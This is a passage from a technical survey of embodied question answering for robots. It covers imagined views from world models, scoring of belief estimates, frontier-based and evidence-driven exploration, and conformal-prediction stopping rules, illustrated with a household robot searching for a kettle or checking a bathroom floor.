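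GPT-4o chose the best action in 46.1% of the single-agent scenarios with the original image alone, and in 85.2% with generated views. People improved much less in these scenarios, from 91.5% to 94.0%, but in scenarios with several agents they improved from 55.2% to 77.4%. The test had just over 200 scenarios, and the same team designed them and made the training scenes, so the generator's predictions may be more accurate on this test than on a real street.

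Lu and colleagues describe the method as a change to the belief update in a POMDP. In place of the real observation and its probability in each state, they multiply the belief by the probability of each generated frame given the one before:

b̂(x) = Π p(ôᵢ₊₁ | ôᵢ, âᵢ) · b(x)

Here ô is a generated frame and â an imagined movement. They write that the result should match the belief the agent would reach by going there. But the true state x doesn't appear in the factor p(ôᵢ₊₁ | ôᵢ, âᵢ), so that factor is the same for every state. It cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and the belief doesn't change.

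A generated frame depends only on the frames the robot already has, what the generator learned in training, and random noise. None of these can reveal whether a particular kitchen has a kettle behind the door. Looking behind the door would show whether the kettle is there, and would raise or lower the robot's belief accordingly.

Generated views can still improve answers, because a VLM doesn't work out everything that its images imply. If it is asked what would be on its left after turning around, it may answer better with a picture of the turned view than by reasoning from the original image. The picture helps in the same way as a sketch in a geometry problem. It may also add another prior, from the generator, about how streets and rooms usually look.

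Questions of this kind make up much of the test for *MindJourney* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The system starts from one image and tries out short movements, such as a few steps forward or a small turn. A generator produces the view after each movement, and a VLM scores how useful the view is for the question. The best views go into a "Helpful Observation Buffer", which the answering model receives along with the original image. The team trained one of the system's two generators mostly on simulated indoor walks, and added video of real places.

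On 150 questions about real images, accuracy rose by 8.1 points on average, and GPT-4.1 gained most, going from 67.3% to 82.6%. On questions about how objects had moved, however, GPT-4o fell from 85.0% to 69.6% with one generator and 60.9% with the other. That may be a loss of only four to six questions, but GPT-4o's accuracy also fell on the same kind of question in a larger synthetic test. GPT-4o's accuracy on the real images peaked after two rounds of imagined movement and dropped slightly after three, because the pictures got worse as the imagined camera moved further from the original view. Yang and colleagues add that the generator doesn't receive the question, so it can produce views that contradict the question's premises.

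*Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling* (Jha, 2025) later compared ways of choosing which generated views to keep, including a new method that checks small claims tied to particular frames. The new method improved results on the real-image questions used for MindJourney. On a harder benchmark, MMSI-Bench, generating more views didn't consistently improve results with any method. The paper suggests that the generated views don't add enough to help with fine-grained reasoning.

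### Keeping observed and imagined apart

The robot in the earlier example has scanned 60% of the kitchen and estimates a 0.65 probability that the kettle is there. It now generates a picture of the other 40%. If it treats the picture as an observation, it will calculate as if it had scanned the whole kitchen. A picture without a kettle would lower the probability to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.29. A picture with a kettle would raise it to 1, because this detector never gives false alarms. In either case, the robot has scanned no more of the kitchen, and random noise in the generator may have determined which picture it produced.

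The robot could instead generate a hundred pictures and count how many show a kettle in the unseen part of the kitchen. If the generator's probabilities matched the robot's, about 56 would. That share is a usable estimate of the probability that a kettle is there, although no single picture is evidence of what the place contains.

Unlabelled generated images also make later checks less reliable. A clear generated picture of a kettle on the worktop would pass the first test in the previous section, because a person would agree that it shows a kettle. A judge scoring support who didn't know it was generated could mark a pure guess as fully supported. Every generated image needs a permanent label that identifies the generator and the real frames it started from. The robot should exclude these images when it calculates its explored share, cites evidence or searches its record for contradictions.

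Yin and colleagues built this separation into 3D-Belief. The system describes a scene as a large set of small coloured blobs in 3D space, each with a code for the kind of thing it belongs to. It keeps the blobs that come from real frames separate from those it generates for unseen areas. When a new frame arrives, the system adds to the observed set and replaces the whole generated set, since the old one may conflict with what the camera now shows. It can also generate several versions of the unseen part to represent different possibilities.

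In 263 simulated cases, Yin and colleagues tested how well the system completes a room from a single view. It correctly classified 90.0% of the cells with a known answer as free or blocked, compared with 25.2% for a baseline that first generates video and then reconstructs the scene from it. The two were almost equal at predicting which objects the room contains, with F1 scores of 0.536 and 0.531. F1 scores don't measure whether objects that appear in 56% of the generated versions are present 56% of the time.

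In the object search described above, an agent using 3D-Belief succeeded in 59.2% of episodes, compared with 45.0% for Gemini. On a real robot, the figures were 55.6% and 23.1%, though these percentages could come from as few as nine and thirteen runs, respectively. The system assumes that nothing in the house changes, so after observing a kettle, it treats the kettle as still being in the same place.

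### Reading an agent's beliefs

An agent's answers show only part of what it expects about a place. To examine more of it, *Theory of Space* (2026) has agents explore text-based or visual environments without a set task and asks them at each step to map what they believe. It also makes an earlier belief false and checks whether the agent revises it. The paper reports that agents often fail to do so, and calls this "belief inertia". A robot with this fault would still believe the kettle was on the cooker after seeing the cooker without it. Even a good prior can mislead such a robot, because the robot does not update it on new evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

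A map that a model draws on request is another output, and may differ from whatever guides its movements. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) tried to read an agent's internal state directly in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. Their simulated agents moved around an L-shaped room with objects of 50 kinds in 10 colours. The agents earned a point for each object they visited and never received a question. Some also had to predict what the camera would show several steps later, which might force them to keep track of which objects were where.

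A separate network, the decoder, then received the agent's internal state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?", and learned to produce a one-word answer. The researchers prevented the decoder's training from changing the agent, so the decoder could use only the information about the room that the agent's state already contained. The next table gives accuracy for a decoder with no view of the room, for an agent that made no predictions, for SimCore, which predicted future images pixel by pixel, and for an agent trained on the questions.

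| Question | No view | No predictions | SimCore | Trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4% | 4% | 72% | 96% |
| What is the colour of the chair near the table? | 9% | 9% | 59% | 72% |
| How many chairs are there? | 24% | 34% | 39% | 45% |
| Is there a cushion? | 63% | 54% | 72% | 60% |
| All types | 29% | 31% | 60% | 63% |

SimCore's state contained facts about the room. The decoder could name combinations that were not in its training data, such as a blue table, although less reliably. Prediction alone was not enough, however, since another agent that learned to pick out the true future view from false ones scored only 32% overall. SimCore did only nine points better than a decoder with no view on whether an object is there at all, which is the question closest to the kettle problem.

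A correct answer from the decoder shows that the information is in the agent's state, but not that the agent uses it. The agent without predictions visited all the objects in the room, even though the decoder could extract almost nothing from its state. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form the decoder can't use. Deeper decoders extracted more from SimCore's state, up to 12 layers, but no depth produced correct answers from the state of the agent without predictions.

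The study also provides little evidence about unseen places. The agents had visited every object before the final question, so the decoder was reading memories. A tester could easily change this by asking whether there is a cushion around the corner before the agent gets there. The decoder already gives a probability for each possible answer, which the tester could compare with what the agent finds. Even then, a reading of "80% cushion" wouldn't show whether the agent had seen part of a cushion or the decoder had learned that most rooms have one. The score without a view is the minimum check for this.

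### Scoring estimates

The usual measure for such comparisons is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.65 to the kettle being in the kitchen and it is there, the score is (0.65 − 1)², or 0.1225. If it isn't there, the score is 0.65², or 0.4225.

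Now suppose that four robots make the same unsuccessful scan in 100 kitchens, and the kettle turns out to be in 65 of them.

| What the robot does | Stated probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 0.65 | 0.2275 |
| Ignores the scan and keeps its prior | 0.80 | 0.2500 |
| Always answers "fifty-fifty" | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Always answers "yes, certainly" | 1.00 | 0.3500 |

By ordinary accuracy, the first, second and fourth robots would tie at 65%, since all three consider the kitchen more likely than not. The Brier score separates them because, if the true frequency is q, a robot that always states p has an expected score of

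q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the same for every robot, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A robot therefore gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

A robot can get a low score, as it can good calibration, from the prior alone. The robot that answers "dry, 95%" without entering any bathroom scores 0.0475, far better than any score in the table, because the kettle question is harder. A tester should therefore compare each robot with one that always states the overall frequency, on the same questions.

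If a robot's estimates decide where it goes, and the tester scores only estimates about places it later sees, errors that keep the robot away from a place are never counted. The agent that believed the corridor was blocked didn't go through it, so its own frames could never have corrected the map. The tester needs to pick places at random and have a person check them.

### When a prior helps and when it fails

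Priors are right more often than not, and they reduce searching. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave agents a coordinate to reach in an unfamiliar building. The agent that predicted hidden space succeeded in 93.0% of runs and took about 172 steps on average, compared with 86.6% and about 226 steps for one that mapped only what its depth camera showed. A robot without any prior would have no reason to look for a kettle in the kitchen before the bathroom. It also couldn't interpret an unsuccessful search, since Bayes' rule requires a prior probability, p. In practice, a robot that doesn't state a prior usually still relies on one.

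But a prior reflects the homes it was estimated from and may be wrong for others. Georgakis and colleagues trained their system on homes in North America and Europe, and they warn that its biases could do harm in hospitals or in homes elsewhere. In a region where most people boil water in a pan, the right prior for a kettle in the kitchen might be 0.2. After the unsuccessful scan, the robot should then answer 10%, but a robot with the usual prior will answer 65%. The robot can't detect this mistake from its frames, because it would see the same bare worktop whichever prior was right.

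Average scores hide such failures because few homes are unusual. The robot that always gives a wet floor a probability of 0.05 scores 0.0025 in each home with a dry floor and 0.9025 in each home with a wet one. A developer should report scores for the two groups separately, and do the same for unusual layouts, homes outside the regions in the training data, and recently rearranged rooms.

People also don't ask questions at random. The elderly user may be asking about the bathroom floor because they heard a tap running. Suppose that owners ask about the floor four times as often when it is wet as when it is dry. The floor is then wet in 0.05 × 4 / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95), or 17%, of the homes where somebody asks, which is more than three times the ordinary rate of 5%. A prior that is calibrated over all bathrooms is therefore too optimistic for the bathrooms people ask about. The robot needed to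 be more than 98% sure to answer "dry", but it can now be only 83% sure. It should drive to the bathroom to check, and give the 83% as an estimate if the owner wants one immediately.

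## Sending the agent to look

A robot can easily drive to the bathroom if it knows where the bathroom is. If it has seen only part of the house, it first has to choose where to look, and poor choices can use up its time without bringing it closer to an answer.

### Frontier exploration

Most methods for choosing where the agent goes next build on frontier exploration, which Brian Yamauchi introduced in 1997. The robot keeps a grid map of free, occupied and unknown cells. Free cells next to unknown ones are frontier cells. The robot groups neighbouring frontier cells into regions, ignores the very small ones, and drives to one of the rest. The view from there fills in some unknown cells and changes the frontiers, so the robot finds the regions again and picks another. *Frontier-Based Exploration* demonstrates the method on a Nomad 200 robot in a real office.

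The basic method does not use the question to decide where to look, so a robot that always drives to the nearest frontier may map the whole living room before it tries the bathroom.

The robot can also run out of frontiers without having seen the whole house. A closed door looks like a wall on the map, since its cells are occupied and no free cell touches the unknown space behind it. If the bathroom door is shut, the robot can finish exploring without capturing a frame of the bathroom.

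### Weighting frontiers by the question

*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to steer the robot towards places that matter for the question. At each stop, the system picks three well-separated points on the visible free floor and marks them A, B and C on the image. It then asks the VLM which direction it would explore to answer the question. The probability the VLM assigns to each letter is that point's local value, L.

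The three local values add up to 1, so one point can score highly even if the whole view is useless. The system therefore also asks whether any direction in the image is worth exploring. The probability of "yes" is the global value, G, and the two combine into a semantic value:

V = exp(τ₁L + τ₂G)

The scaling factors τ₁ and τ₂ set how strongly the VLM's preferences count. The system stores V on the map. For each frontier, it takes the value V at the frontier itself and the average value V′ of the points up to 3 m beyond it, and calculates a weight:

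w = exp(V + V′)

It then picks a frontier at random, with probability proportional to w.

Suppose the owner has asked about the bathroom floor. One frontier is a half-open door with tiles behind it, where L is 0.6 and G is 0.9. The other is a passage behind the sofa, in a different image, where L is also 0.6 but G is 0.3. If V′ is the same for both, it doesn't affect the choice.

| Scaling (τ₁ = τ₂) | V, tiled doorway | V, passage | Chance of choosing the doorway |
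|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 2.46 | 88% |
| 3 | 90.0 | 14.9 | Practically 100% |

The system also spreads each value over nearby points on the map, which would usually narrow these gaps. But the example shows the risk of a strong weighting. If the tiles turn out to belong to a laundry room and the values don't change, the robot with a scaling of 1 will try the passage after eight or nine choices on average, while the robot with a scaling of 3 will keep choosing the laundry room as long as a frontier remains there.

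Ren and colleagues tried scalings of 1, 3 and 5 on 500 questions about simulated homes. Too strong a weighting made the robot faster at the start but less successful later, probably because the VLM's directions are sometimes wrong. Too weak a weighting was also inefficient. Leaving out the global value similarly raised success early on, but the robot then tended to get stuck in badly chosen places.

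Overall, the weighted method needed fewer steps than plain frontier exploration to reach the same success rate. It helped most with questions about counts and existence, which often name the place to look, as in "are there some towels in the bathroom". To answer "where is the piano?", the robot had to explore most of the home anyway.

A VLM's ranking of frontiers can also change from one step to the next. If two frontiers at opposite ends of a hall have nearly equal scores, the robot may set off towards one, turn back halfway, and then turn again. *Prune-Then-Plan* (Frahm, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reduced this by using the VLM only to rule frontiers out. Two people labelled about 5,500 frontiers, of which roughly 3,600 were bad, meaning irrelevant to the question or unlikely to reveal anything new. The system divides each frontier's score by the highest score at that step and calculates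 the share of these bad frontiers that scored at least as high. With three frontiers, it keeps the best-scoring one if this share is at most 1/6, the next if it is at most 1/4, and the last if it is at most 1/2, stopping at the first failure. The robot then drives to the nearest frontier that was kept. That frontier tends to remain the nearest as the robot approaches it, so the robot changes direction less often.

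On 1,787 questions from EXPRESS-Bench, this method had a support-weighted score of 39.5, compared with 37.8 when the VLM chose directly and 36.9 when the robot always took the nearest frontier. The gain is modest, and the method has little protection against a VLM that is confidently wrong. The frontier the VLM rates highest always has a relative score of 1, so the system never rules it out.

Other systems change what the VLM scores. *OpenFrontier* (2026) combines the VLM's probability for each frontier with an estimate of how much unknown space lies behind it. *Expand Your SCOPE* (2025) also scores each frontier on whether it leads to other unseen areas. That could help when a hallway contains nothing of interest but may be the only way to the bathroom.

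### Choosing an action that reveals the answer

Frontiers help a robot find a room, but not decide what to do inside it. Once the robot has mapped the kitchen, following frontiers won't lead it to look behind the toaster or lift a lid. Hong and colleagues designed ESI-Bench to test such choices. Its agents have 30 steps to answer, and they can move, turn, tilt the camera, pick up and place objects, fill containers with water and pour from them.

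The researchers tested models in four conditions to separate errors in choosing actions from errors in reading images: with a single image, 30 images from a random path, a free choice of actions, and images from a reference sequence of actions that reveals the answer. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in each condition and the accuracy of people who chose their own actions.

| Question | One image | 30 random images | Own actions | Reference images | People, own actions |
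|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object inside the glass? | 30.3% | 36.7% | 66.1% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| Are the objects touching? | 40.0% | 41.7% | 64.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| How many objects are in an enclosed space? | 5.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| How are objects related, given a mirror? | 50.4% | 38.9% | 54.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| What shape do the objects form? | 25.3% | 20.4% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 74.3% |

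In the first three rows, GPT-5 could usually answer from the right images but often failed to get them. Hong and colleagues call this action blindness. Thirty random images were little better than one, and sometimes worse. In the last two rows, even the reference images hardly helped, so sending the agent to look again probably wouldn't help much.

The models tend to settle on an answer early, which also affects where they look. Asked whether an object was a cupboard or a piano, one model guessed cupboard, moved backwards and to the left, and became more confident in the wrong answer. It never looked from an angle that could have shown the object was a piano.

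### EviSeek

EviSeek, by Li and colleagues, is designed to prevent this by making the agent state what it needs to see before it acts. It controls every stage by prompting an ordinary VLM and needs no extra training.

Suppose the owner asks a robot with an arm, "Is there a kettle in the left-hand cupboard?" The VLM uses the question and the first image to list evidence demands, which are observations that would settle the question. A demand must not assume an answer, so "the inside of the left-hand cupboard" is acceptable but "the kettle in the cupboard" is not. An agent given the second demand might treat an empty shelf as a failed search and keep looking for a kettle, instead of answering "no".

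The VLM then plans two to five subtasks, each serving one demand. A subtask's goal is a result, such as "a frame showing the back wall of the open cupboard", rather than a list of movements. A comparison gets a separate subtask for each side. If the first image doesn't show an object named in the question, the first subtask is to find it.

For each subtask, the VLM picks either a physical action or a short manoeuvre, such as approaching an object, circling it, or raising the camera and looking down. The system converts the manoeuvre into basic movements, each using one of the 30 steps. The VLM then chooses which of the resulting frames to keep on an evidence board, which stores each frame with the action that produced it, the action's result, the subtask and the demand. When the plan is finished or the steps run out, the VLM normally answers from the question, the demands and the board, without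 the rest of the history.

A subtask can end without any evidence. If the cupboard door sticks, the system marks the subtask as timed out and goes on to the next one. The VLM can also end a subtask without having kept a frame. The answering prompt doesn't state which demands remain unmet, and it forbids answering "not sure", so the robot could say "no kettle" about a cupboard it never opened. The board makes this failure easy to detect, since a checker can look for demands that have no frame attached, but the main version of EviSeek has no such check.

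Li and colleagues compared EviSeek with a single VLM that chose one action at a time. Both had the same available actions and step limit. The comparison used 3,436 of the 3,502 questions in the public release of ESI-Bench, which has more questions than the 3,081 tasks counted in its paper.

| Type of question | Number | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | With EviSeek | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | With EviSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
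| All | 3,436 | 45.6% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Shape formed by objects | 568 | 17.6% | 43.7% | 23.6% | 36.1% |
| Appearance depends on viewpoint | 437 | 59.5% | 78.9% | 82.8% | 88.1% |
| Physical dynamics | 150 | 65.3% | 53.3% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Mirrors | 300 | 44.0% | 44.3% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Metric comparison | 319 | 42.0% | 33.5% | 52.7% | 44.5% |

The overall gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but most of them come from a narrow part of the benchmark, the shape and viewpoint questions. With Qwen, these questions account for about 233 of EviSeek's net gain of 244 correct answers. With Gemini, they account for about 94 of 126. In Li and colleagues' example of a shape question, the frame that settles the answer is a view from above. A household robot with a camera at a fixed height couldn't take that frame, so it might gain less from the method.

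Accuracy on metric comparison questions, which cover relative sizes and distances, fell with both models. The whole drop came from questions about size, where accuracy fell from 26.9% to 6.6% with Qwen and from 39.5% to 22.2% with Gemini. Accuracy on distance questions rose slightly. Li and colleagues note that the board doesn't contain a measured model of the space. Frames taken from different distances could therefore make a small vase look larger than a big one.

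The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, suggest that both the demands and the board matter. Removing the demands but keeping the subtasks lowered Qwen's accuracy from 52.7% to 46.6%, close to its score without EviSeek. The researchers then reused the recorded runs and changed only what the answering model received. Accuracy was 47.6% with the full text history and the most recent views, and 47.4% with frames sampled at regular intervals instead of chosen ones.

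The share of answers that were both correct and supported by images, calculated as in the section on checking answers, rose from 31.9% to 38.7% with Qwen and from 43.2% to 47.8% with Gemini. This is some evidence that the agents answered better because they saw more of what mattered, but the pattern doesn't hold for every type of question. On questions about partly hidden objects, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 86.3%, while its share of correct and supported answers fell from 37.9% to 35.3%. Most of its correct answers there had incomplete visual support, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

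Li and colleagues also adapted EviSeek to EXPRESS-Bench, where the agent can only navigate. This version does check which demands it has met and can change its plan. Its support-weighted score was 41.6, compared with 19.5 for a single VLM and 49.9 for Fine-EQA, which uses a depth camera, a map and frontiers. EviSeek did best when the score also took path length into account. It might make sense to use frontiers to find the room and evidence demands to decide what to look at there, but Li and colleagues didn't test this combination.

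### What looking costs

Sending the agent to look takes computing and time, and sometimes causes disturbance. EviSeek reduced the text and image data that Gemini processed per question by about 14%, but increased the agent's average number of steps from 10.7 to 12.2. The extra steps add little time in a simulator, but a real robot has to drive them while the owner waits.

The scoring rule from the section on unanswerable questions can help decide whether a trip is worthwhile. Let U be the robot's expected score from its best response without looking, h the chance that the trip will settle the question, and k the cost of the trip on the same scale, where a correct answer is worth 1. If the trip fails, the robot still has its original response. It should therefore go if h + (1 − h)U − k is greater than U, which simplifies to

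k < h(1 − U)

For the wet floor, the robot is 83% sure of "dry" and the penalty for a wrong answer is 50, so its best response without looking is to decline, and U is 0. If it has a 90% chance of getting a clear view, the trip is worth making if its penalty is below 0.9. If the robot is instead 95% sure of a kettle's colour from a distant frame, and the penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, U is 0.90. With the same chance of a clear view, the trip is worth making only if its penalty is below 0.09.

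### Where looking fails

A robot without an arm can drive to a closed cupboard and ask the owner to open it, which is better than photographing the closed door from several angles. The robot's view inside also needs to show the back of the shelf, or part of the cupboard will remain unseen.

A physical test can change the fact in question. Some agents in ESI-Bench checked whether a chestnut was in a glass by emptying the glass. This can remove the chestnut, so the record needs frames from before and after the test, and the answer should describe the state before it. Some tests, such as tipping a kettle to find out whether it contains boiling water, are unacceptable in a home.

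The simulator makes physical tests easier to interpret than they would be in a home. It reports whether an action succeeded, and one of EviSeek's prompts tells the VLM to trust these reports over what the image seems to show. After a stacking action, the simulator reports whether the objects stayed up once they had settled. A real robot would have to work this out from its own sensors. Even with these reports, EviSeek reduced Qwen's accuracy on stacking questions from 55.1% to 39.3%.

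Mirrors are difficult for a different reason. The camera gets a clear image, but the object isn't where it appears to be. Hong and colleagues found that models reported objects in mirrors that weren't there, or couldn't match a reflection to the real object. A robot that sees a kettle and its reflection might report two kettles. It should count only the objects it has found directly, not their reflections.

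Some rooms are locked or private. If someone is in the bathroom, the owner's question doesn't give the robot permission to go in with a camera. The robot should say the door was shut and it hasn't seen the floor. It may also need to change its estimate, because a shut door could mean someone is showering, which makes a wet floor more likely. If it repeats "83% dry" after the trip, the owner may think it has checked the floor.

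A frame can also show the right object without showing the property the question is about. Suppose the owner asks whether the kettle is switched on, and the switch is 2 cm wide. In a 640-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree field of view, the switch is less than 2 pixels across from 4 m away and about 13 pixels across from half a metre. Frontier exploration doesn't reward moving closer, because that reveals no new floor. Ren and colleagues found that extra steps didn't improve success on questions about an object's state, such as whether the air conditioning is on, because these often involve small objects or need very close views.

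The direction of the view matters too, since the back of a sofa can hide whatever is on the seat. When Ren and colleagues stored the direction of each view and used it to choose where to go, success rose only from 58.4% to 59.3%. They attribute many of the remaining failures to the VLM, which often answered wrongly even when the relevant object was in view. On a real robot, for example, it got the floor number wrong when given an image of lifts with a "2" on the sign. Replacing the VLM with GPT-4V raised success in simulation to 73.9%. GPT-4V also chose the directions, however, so part of that gain may come from better exploration.

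## Deciding when the agent has looked enough

An exploring robot has to choose after every frame whether to answer or keep looking. If it stops too early, it answers from what it expected beforehand, and if it stops too late, it keeps its owner waiting while it looks at rooms that no longer affect the answer. The robot can't check its answer against the truth, so it has to use some other signal to decide when to stop, and the signals a VLM provides are often misleading.

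### Simple stopping rules

For a multiple-choice question, a VLM gives each answer y a probability f(y). One rule stops the robot when the entropy of these probabilities falls below a threshold:

H = −Σ f(y) log f(y)

Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.1 requires that answer to have about 98% of the probability. Ren and colleagues found that their VLM gave highly confident answers even when the camera faced an empty wall. In one of their tests on a real robot, the entropy rule ended the search at step 1 with a wrong answer. With two other rules, the robot kept looking and answered correctly.

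Another rule stops the search when a view's relevance reaches a threshold. The system asks the VLM whether it is confident about answering from the current view, and takes the probability of "yes" as the relevance. This helps the robot ignore some empty walls, but useful views often score too low. Ren and colleagues examined simulated runs in which the most relevant view led to the correct answer, and in most of them that view's relevance was below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would have kept searching until its time ran out.

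The system can also ask the model for a numerical confidence score. The single-VLM agent that Li and colleagues compared with EviSeek has a stopping threshold of 0.80. GraphEQA, by Saxena and colleagues, stops if its planner either outputs that it is confident, whatever its score, or gives a score above 0.9. MemoryEQA, described in *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering*, has the VLM pick a confidence level from a multiple-choice list. Fine-EQA, by Jiang and colleagues, asks the VLM at each step whether it has gathered all the essential information.

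If stated confidence were calibrated, at least 80% of the answers that pass a threshold of 0.80 would be right. When it is miscalibrated, a stated confidence of 0.80 might correspond to 95% accuracy on questions about colour and 40% on questions about counts. The robot would then look for longer than necessary when asked about colour and stop too soon when asked about counts. A developer can adjust the threshold by trial and error, but won't know what error rate to expect in the next home.

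### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the threshold so that the error rate is known in advance. It measures how low the VLM's probabilities fall for correct answers on past questions and sets the threshold accordingly, without correcting those probabilities.

Suppose a developer has nine past questions with known answers, the calibration set. The VLM gave the correct answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Each question's nonconformity score is 1 minus this probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. A high score means that the VLM gave the correct answer little probability. For N questions and an error rate ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

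k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With an error rate of 20%, k is 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.70. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the VLM gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. The score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the prediction set contains the correct answer. This is called the coverage guarantee, and it holds even if the VLM's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse VLM produces larger sets, but they still contain the correct answer 80% of the time.

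### From one image to a whole search

A robot takes many frames, and could lose the correct answer at any of them. If it applied a 10% error rate to each frame separately, it could lose the correct answer in up to half of all runs after only five frames. Ren and colleagues avoid this by treating a whole episode as one example. For each frame t and answer y, they calculate a score from the frame's relevance and the answer's probability:

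ρₜ(y) = relevanceₜ × (fₜ(y) − 1)

The score lies between −1 and 0. An answer's score for the episode is its lowest score in any frame up to the time limit. In each calibration episode, the nonconformity value is 1 minus the correct answer's episode score. With 300 calibration episodes and a 10% error rate, k is 301 × 0.9, or 270.9. Rounding up, the threshold q is the 271st smallest of these values.

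In a new home, the robot keeps an answer y at frame t if ρₜ(y) is at least 1 − q. It then intersects the sets of answers kept at each frame, so an answer that fails at any frame is permanently excluded. The robot stops when only one answer is left.

For example, the owner asks where the kettle is and offers four possibilities. Calibration gave q = 1.5, so the score threshold is −0.5. The robot photographs the hallway, then the kitchen.

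| | Worktop | Cooker | Table | Windowsill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, relevance 0.05: probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hallway: score | −0.015 | −0.045 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Kitchen, relevance 0.9: probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Kitchen: score | −0.090 | −0.855 | −0.873 | −0.882 |

The hallway view excludes no answers. Its relevance is 0.05, so no score can fall below −0.05, whatever probabilities the VLM gives. The kitchen view excludes three answers, and the robot stops and replies that the kettle is on the worktop.

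The formula gives an answer a low score only when the view is relevant and the VLM assigns that answer a low probability. An irrelevant view scores every answer close to 0, the maximum, so it rules none of them out. This doesn't match Ren and colleagues' explanation that the score is large when the VLM is confident in an answer and the image is highly relevant. The formula is still the right one for this method, because if irrelevant views scored low, a single view of an empty wall would give the correct answer a very low episode score.

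Their explanation would fit the rule in *CommCP* (2026), a system in which several robots answer questions together. The rule multiplies relevance by each answer's probability and stops the search when exactly one product exceeds a user-chosen threshold. In the example, the highest product is 0.035 in the hallway and 0.81 in the kitchen. This rule also ignores the hallway, but it applies to each view separately, and a hand-chosen threshold has no known error rate.

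Calibration also corrects relevance scores that are uniformly too low. If the VLM halved all of them, every ρ would halve, and so would the score threshold, so the robot would keep the same answers. Calibration can't correct a VLM that gives high relevance to the wrong views. If a frame of a toaster has a relevance of 0.8 and the VLM gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.2, the score is −0.64, and the robot discards the correct answer. Calibration allows for such mistakes by using the lowest score in each episode. If they are common, the threshold falls and the robot has to look longer.

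### Results on HM-EQA

Ren and colleagues tested the rule on HM-EQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions about 267 scanned buildings. GPT-4V wrote the questions from twelve random views of each building, and the researchers removed any that were too simple or were about objects a person couldn't find in the views. The remaining questions include where a black suitcase is and whether someone left a jacket by the front door. The step limit is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, which gives 30 steps for a 100 m² home.

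They used 300 questions for calibration and 200 for testing, and varied each rule's threshold to see how its success rate changed with the number of steps. The entropy rule did much worse than the conformal rule because it stopped too early. The relevance rule did better than the entropy rule, but needed more steps than the conformal rule to reach high success rates. At 58% success, it used about 85% of the permitted steps, compared with about 71% for the conformal rule. In the 100 m² home, that is a difference of about four steps.

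On a real robot, the conformal and relevance rules each led to correct answers in four of six trials. The robot stopped earlier under the conformal rule in two trials, but in one of these it answered wrongly under both rules. Six trials are too few to compare success rates. The researchers chose thresholds that gave about 50% success in simulation, so the trials don't test a guarantee of 90% success.

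None of the experiments directly tests the guarantee. Ren and colleagues report success and step counts, but not how often the final set contained the correct answer or how often the robot stopped on a single answer. The low success rate limits the second figure, though, because the robot answered only about 60% of the questions correctly even with every permitted step. If the guarantee held at a 10% error rate, at most 10% of runs could have ended on a single wrong answer and at most about 60% on a single correct one, so at least about 30% would have reached the time limit without narrowing the set to one answer.

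### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't cover the answer the robot gives when time runs out. If several answers remain, or none, it returns the most probable answer from its most relevant view. When several remain, the guarantee still holds for the set, so the robot could instead give the owner the whole set, such as "on the worktop or the table". If none remain, the robot has ruled out the correct answer, assuming it was on the list. An empty set therefore identifies the run as one of the errors, but the robot still gives an answer.

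The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If it allows an error rate of ε and a share s of runs stop on a single answer, up to ε/s of those answers can be wrong. With ε at 10% and half of the runs stopping this way, the limit is 20%. The errors can also be concentrated in one type of question. Counting questions make up 16% of HM-EQA, so the robot could get more than 60% of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

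The 90% coverage is also an average over calibration sets. Some sets of 300 episodes are easier than others and produce a threshold that is too strict, so the robot discards too many correct answers. For about one set in a hundred, the true coverage would be about 86% or lower. A developer who uses one set for years keeps that set's coverage throughout, but can protect against low coverage by calibrating for a lower error rate than they promise. With 400 episodes, calibrating for about 7% gives 99% confidence that the true error rate is no more than 10%.

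The method also assumes that the new home and question come from the same source as the calibration episodes. This assumption is probably easier to meet in the HM-EQA test than in an owner's home. The test's 500 questions cover only 267 scenes and the researchers split them at random, so many test questions must concern a building that was also in the calibration set, which an owner's home won't be. Owners may also ask different kinds of questions from the ones GPT-4V wrote for the test, and some will have no correct answer on the list, like the faulty questions that Wu and colleagues collected.

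The frames also depend on the robot's route. If a developer changes how the robot chooses frontiers, for instance by adopting the pruning method of Frahm and colleagues, the robot will see different views, and the guarantee for the old threshold will no longer hold. Changing the camera or the VLM, or extending the time limit, also invalidates the guarantee.

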